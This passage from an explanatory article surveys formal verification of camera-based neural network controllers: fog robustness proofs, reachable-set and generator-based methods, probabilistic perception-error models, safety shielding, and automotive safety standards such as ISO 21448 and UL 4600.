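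But they drove those laps at full strength. A car in full-strength fog never receives the image for s = 0.41, so the larger bias there can't explain why it left the lane. At full strength, the calculation puts the steering within tolerance. The verdict "not proved" was right in both cases, but the reason given for it doesn't account for the crashes, and an ordinary test drive had already exposed both failures. The fog result is also marginal, because the 1.01 falls below 1 if T is less than 1.84 seconds. Nobody has yet driven at the intermediate strengths, but Ghalan and colleagues plan to.

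A more likely explanation is that the test averages the steering error over the whole lap. Suppose fog causes an error of ten times the tolerance at five consecutive points and has no effect at the other 128. The average is then 50/133, or 0.38 of the tolerance, and the network passes. But the points are 1.6 seconds apart, so the error lasts about eight seconds, and at ten times the tolerance the car runs out of room in 0.6 seconds. Errors to the left on one stretch can also cancel errors to the right on another. Averaging over 1.85 seconds would fit the derivation better, but a window that short contains only one or two of the recorded points, which makes the test close to the worst-frame test that rejected good networks. A window of that length would need images recorded much closer together.

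The tolerance also assumes that the car starts in the middle of the lane. In clear conditions, the clear-trained arterial network already strays by up to 0.42 m. If fog pushes the car the same way at that spot, only 0.25 m of the assumed 0.67 m remains, or 37%. In the one arterial case that passed, low sun with the network trained on all four conditions, the car came right up to the 0.67 m limit when driven.

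The proof also doesn't cover images from a car that has drifted. The verifier uses images recorded along the lap, but a drifting car sees the road from further left or right and at a different angle. Whether the car recovers depends on how the classifier labels those images.

The blends also only approximate weaker fog. If full-strength fog hides 90% of a distant object and 10% of a near one, then by the usual formula, fog half as dense hides 68% of the distant object and 5% of the near one. The blend at s = 0.5 hides 45% and 5%.

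The verifier proves a limit on the average steering deviation over a set of recorded images. The evidence linking that limit to whether the car stays in its lane is an observed match in 10 of 12 cases, which is encouraging but not proof. Since computing one bound takes only a few minutes on a graphics processor, it could be a quick way to decide which conditions to drive first.

### Following the vehicle step by step

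A proof for the closed loop starts with a range of vehicle positions instead of a list of images. The verifier bounds the images the camera could record from those positions, the commands the network could output for those images, and the positions the vehicle could then reach. These final positions form the *reachable set* after one step, and the verifier repeats the calculation from that set.

Suppose a car is up to 1 m from the lane centre, its network estimates the offset y with an error e of at most 0.2 m, and each step moves the car back by half the estimate. The new offset is y − 0.5(y + e) = 0.5y − 0.5e, which is at most 0.6 m. Over many steps, this bound shrinks towards 0.2 m. A verifier that treats the offset and the estimate as independent allows an offset of 1 m together with a correction of 0.6 m in the wrong direction, which adds up to 1.6 m. Its reachable set therefore grows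 at every step until it includes the roadside. The interval bounds for the three-pixel network were too loose for the same reason, because they lost the shared dependence on the middle pixel.

The hard part is proving that the error stays within 0.2 m at every position the car can reach and in all the light and weather it may meet, because no formula describes what a camera records on a road. Researchers have tried replacing the camera with a trained generator, calculating the image from simple geometry, and using error statistics instead of images.

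### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) verified a network used to steer a light aircraft as it taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. (This is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz of Reluplex.) The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The controller then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

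Katz and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. It produces an image from p, θ and two further numbers, which represent other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Joining the generator to the steering network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The verifier divides the possible values of p and θ into small cells and computes the range of steering angles for each, which determines the cells the aircraft can reach next. It marks every cell off the runway as unsafe, then marks every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, and repeats this step until there are no more to mark. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell will stay on the runway. Katz and colleagues used this method to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and approaches the centre within a few seconds.

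The proof holds for the images the generator can produce. To judge how well these match the simulator's images, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. But all the training images show the same 200-metre stretch of one runway, so a small distance is no evidence of how well the generator reproduces skid marks or lighting elsewhere.

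The task is also much simpler than driving. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, say that two simplifications made verification tractable. The images are reduced from 200×360 pixels in colour to 8×16 in grey, and a smaller network imitates the original convolutional generator. Shrinking the images doesn't weaken the proof, because the steering network itself works on the small images, but the smaller generator adds another approximation to the proof's model of the camera.

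Emergency braking is closer to a car's task. One network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from a 32×32 CARLA image, and a second sets the brakes 20 times a second. The verifier must check whether the car always stops in time for each of 10,000 cells of distance and speed. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares its results with those of Cai and colleagues.

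| Generator | Verified by | Safe cells | Unsafe cells | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images, older type | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey images, older type | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour images, new type | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A cell counts as unsafe if any simulated run from it fails. Some of these failures may not be due to the network. Under full braking the car decelerates at 7.9 m/s², so at 10 m/s it needs over 6 m to stop, whatever the network does.

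More than half of the safe cells in the second row, 3,774, needed a calculation that runs backward from the collision. The verifier computes the states from which a crash is still possible and shows that, at some point along the way, the car can't be in any of them. It therefore doesn't have to follow a growing reachable set until the car stops. All but three of the undecided cells in the last row still had to be analyzed.

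The new type of generator replaces the noise inputs with physical quantities for lighting and weather, so a range of inputs corresponds to a range of conditions. Its colour images are also closer to the simulator's, scoring 0.823 for structural similarity (1 means identical), compared with 0.489 for an older generator with 130 times as many parameters. The differences are still visible, however, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee links the generator to the camera. A proven limit on the generator's error at each pixel would provide that guarantee, as described for learned blur, but nobody has proved one for this generator.

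The colour result also required a different perception network. The benchmark's original network uses attention, the mechanism of vision transformers, and estimates the distance with an average error of 0.17 m. Within 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved only 10 cells safe with this network, compared with 120 for a small convolutional network whose average error is 0.38 m. As with interval training, the network that is easier to verify is less accurate.

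### Calculating the image from the vehicle's state

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) splits the scene into separate objects, such as a cart and the pole balanced on it, instead of using a trained generator. It moves each object by a formula that depends on the state of the system. DeepG, the method for rotations and translations described earlier, then bounds the value of every pixel of each object between two linear functions.

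The objects are recombined into one image using masks. Each object's mask α is 1 where the object covers a pixel, 0 where it doesn't, and in between where it covers part of one. The combined pixel is α times the object's brightness plus (1 − α) times the brightness behind it. For example, if an object of brightness 0.2 half covers the middle pixel of the plain row, which has brightness 0.5, that pixel becomes 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.35. Since both the mask and the object's brightness vary with the state, CROWN has to bound their product. It then carries the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion to the next state.

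These bounds contain every real state of the system, provided the formulas describe the image correctly. Estornell and colleagues tested the method on three standard control problems (a cart with a pole, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm), using colour images of up to 100×100 pixels. Bounding the images took from 0.12 seconds for the pendulum at 10×10 pixels to 26.2 seconds for the arm at 100×100. The reachable sets remained useful for several steps but grew looser with each one, especially for the second joint of the arm. The experiments show these sets but don't use them to prove a safety property, such as that the pole stays upright.

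Estornell and colleagues state that the method needs a known state, a known motion model and a scene that can be divided into objects. A simulator provides all three. On a road, someone would have to supply a picture and a motion model for every hedge, shadow and passing lorry.

### Counting perception errors

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, model the perception network's errors rather than the images. They divide the vehicle's possible states into cells, run the network on many images from each cell, and count how often its estimate is off by each amount. If 10 of 100 estimates are off by one unit, the true frequency lies between about 5% and 18% with 95% confidence. A model checker, a program that analyses all possible runs of a model, then searches these ranges for the frequencies that make a safe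 run least likely.

The result is a lower bound on the probability that a run is safe, which holds with a stated confidence that the data captured the true frequencies. Peper and colleagues applied this to the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to gather speed in a valley to climb a hill. They took 100 noisy images in each of 1,008 cells. From two start states, the car reaches the top within 200 steps with a probability of at least 0.9991. But both states are on the final slope at or near top speed, only about four steps from the goal, so the proof doesn't cover the difficult part of the climb.

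In a second exercise, a vehicle drives to a marked point that it can locate only roughly. The guaranteed minimum probability of success from the far corner was 0.69, although all 1,000 simulated runs succeeded. The guarantee depends heavily on the size of the grid cells. In a separate test, halving their width raised it from 0.036 to 0.9998.

Peper and colleagues also check whether the model still fits in a new environment, which most other methods leave to the reader. They collect new data and compute a confidence, the probability that the error frequencies there fall within the original ranges. It was between 0.65 and 0.78 when the environment hadn't changed. It was zero in ten environments where the estimates were strongly biased and the vehicle reached its goal in about half the runs or fewer. They left out milder changes because they couldn't classify them with certainty, so the check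 has been tested only on easy cases. The confidence is also a median over the cells, so up to half of them may fit worse, and these could be the ones where the vehicle is in danger. Using the lowest value would be safer, but cells with little data would then dominate the result.

The model also assumes that errors on successive images are independent. Suppose glare causes a network to misclassify 10% of images, and a car leaves its lane after ten errors in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability that the network misclassifies ten given images is 1 in 10 billion. If the glare lasts for the whole bend, so that the network misclassifies all ten images or none, the probability is 1 in 10.

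*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that restricts a taxiing aircraft's actions while it moves, rather than proving a property in advance. The perception network outputs a set of possible positions that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability, and the software allows an action only if it is safe for every position in the set. The 95% comes from calibration images and holds only if they resemble the images the aircraft encounters. But restricting the aircraft's actions changes where it goes, and therefore which images it encounters.

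Small risks also add up. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if an aircraft has perfect perception and every permitted action carries a risk of at most λ, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.01 and 100 steps, this limit is 63%. Sometimes no action is safe for every possible position, and then the software has to hand over to a pilot or stop.

### Standards and safety cases

A manufacturer has to justify the safety of the whole vehicle, and several standards describe how. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a network misreading a sign in low sun. It calls for manufacturers to look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations they haven't thought of. ISO/PAS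 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles and calls for a reasoned argument that they meet their safety requirements, including an argument about the data used to train and test them. UL 4600 covers autonomous products as a whole and calls for a *safety case*, a written argument that breaks the claim "this vehicle is acceptably safe" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The manufacturer largely chooses what evidence to use.

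Ghalan and colleagues argue that all these standards have trouble with networks that turn images directly into driving commands, because nobody can list the ways they fail. Test driving alone can't make up for this. They cite an estimate that it would take 6.62 billion km of test driving to show an improvement on a road with one fatal accident per 662 million km. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would need about 150 years to cover that distance.

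A robustness proof can be evidence for one of the smaller claims, such as that a car won't misread a speed limit sign at dusk and speed as a result.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The stated range of brightness includes dusk on the roads where the car will drive | Light measurements |
| The perturbation set contains the images the camera records in that light | Comparison with real photographs |
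| The network keeps its label throughout the set, for each test image | Robustness proof |
| The test images represent the signs the car will meet | Statistics |
| The code in the car gives the same labels as the verified network | Rounding bounds, or verification of the code itself |
| An occasional wrong label doesn't lead to dangerous speed | Analysis and tests of the vehicle |

The proof can replace many tests at intermediate brightness levels, but an error in any other row can make it irrelevant. It also can't reveal hazards that nobody has put into the perturbation set, which are a main concern of ISO 21448. Counterexamples may be more useful here than proofs, because engineers can reproduce them on a test track and check whether they trigger dangerous behaviour.

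The first row depends on the *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to operate. Evidence from one domain may not apply to another. Ghalan and colleagues used the same method and tolerance on the highway and the arterial road, but of the two networks trained on all four conditions, only the highway one passed in fog and at night. They attribute the difference to the arterial road itself, whose tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 m, compared with 45 to 63 m on the highway. They had ruled out network size and image resolution, and 16 retrained networks all failed a stricter driving test on the arterial road.

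An outside assessor needs the trained weights to repeat such a proof, and a manufacturer may not want to share them. Ghalan and colleagues also warn that "certified", a common word in this research, does not mean regulatory approval.

### Use in industry

There seems to be no public account of a carmaker relying on a robustness proof in a production vehicle's safety case. Ghalan and colleagues write that automotive validation has barely begun to adopt the method, and that the usual approach is to test, fix what fails and collect the results in a safety case. They cite Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, as an example of a company with an explicit safety case.

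The industrial examples described earlier, veriFIRE's wildfire detector and the competition benchmark named after the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, come from outside the car industry. Universities or public research institutes developed all seven tools that Kaulen and colleagues ranked in 2025. Companies may be using these tools without publishing the results, since PyRAT, for example, is available from the French research agency CEA under a commercial-style closed licence.
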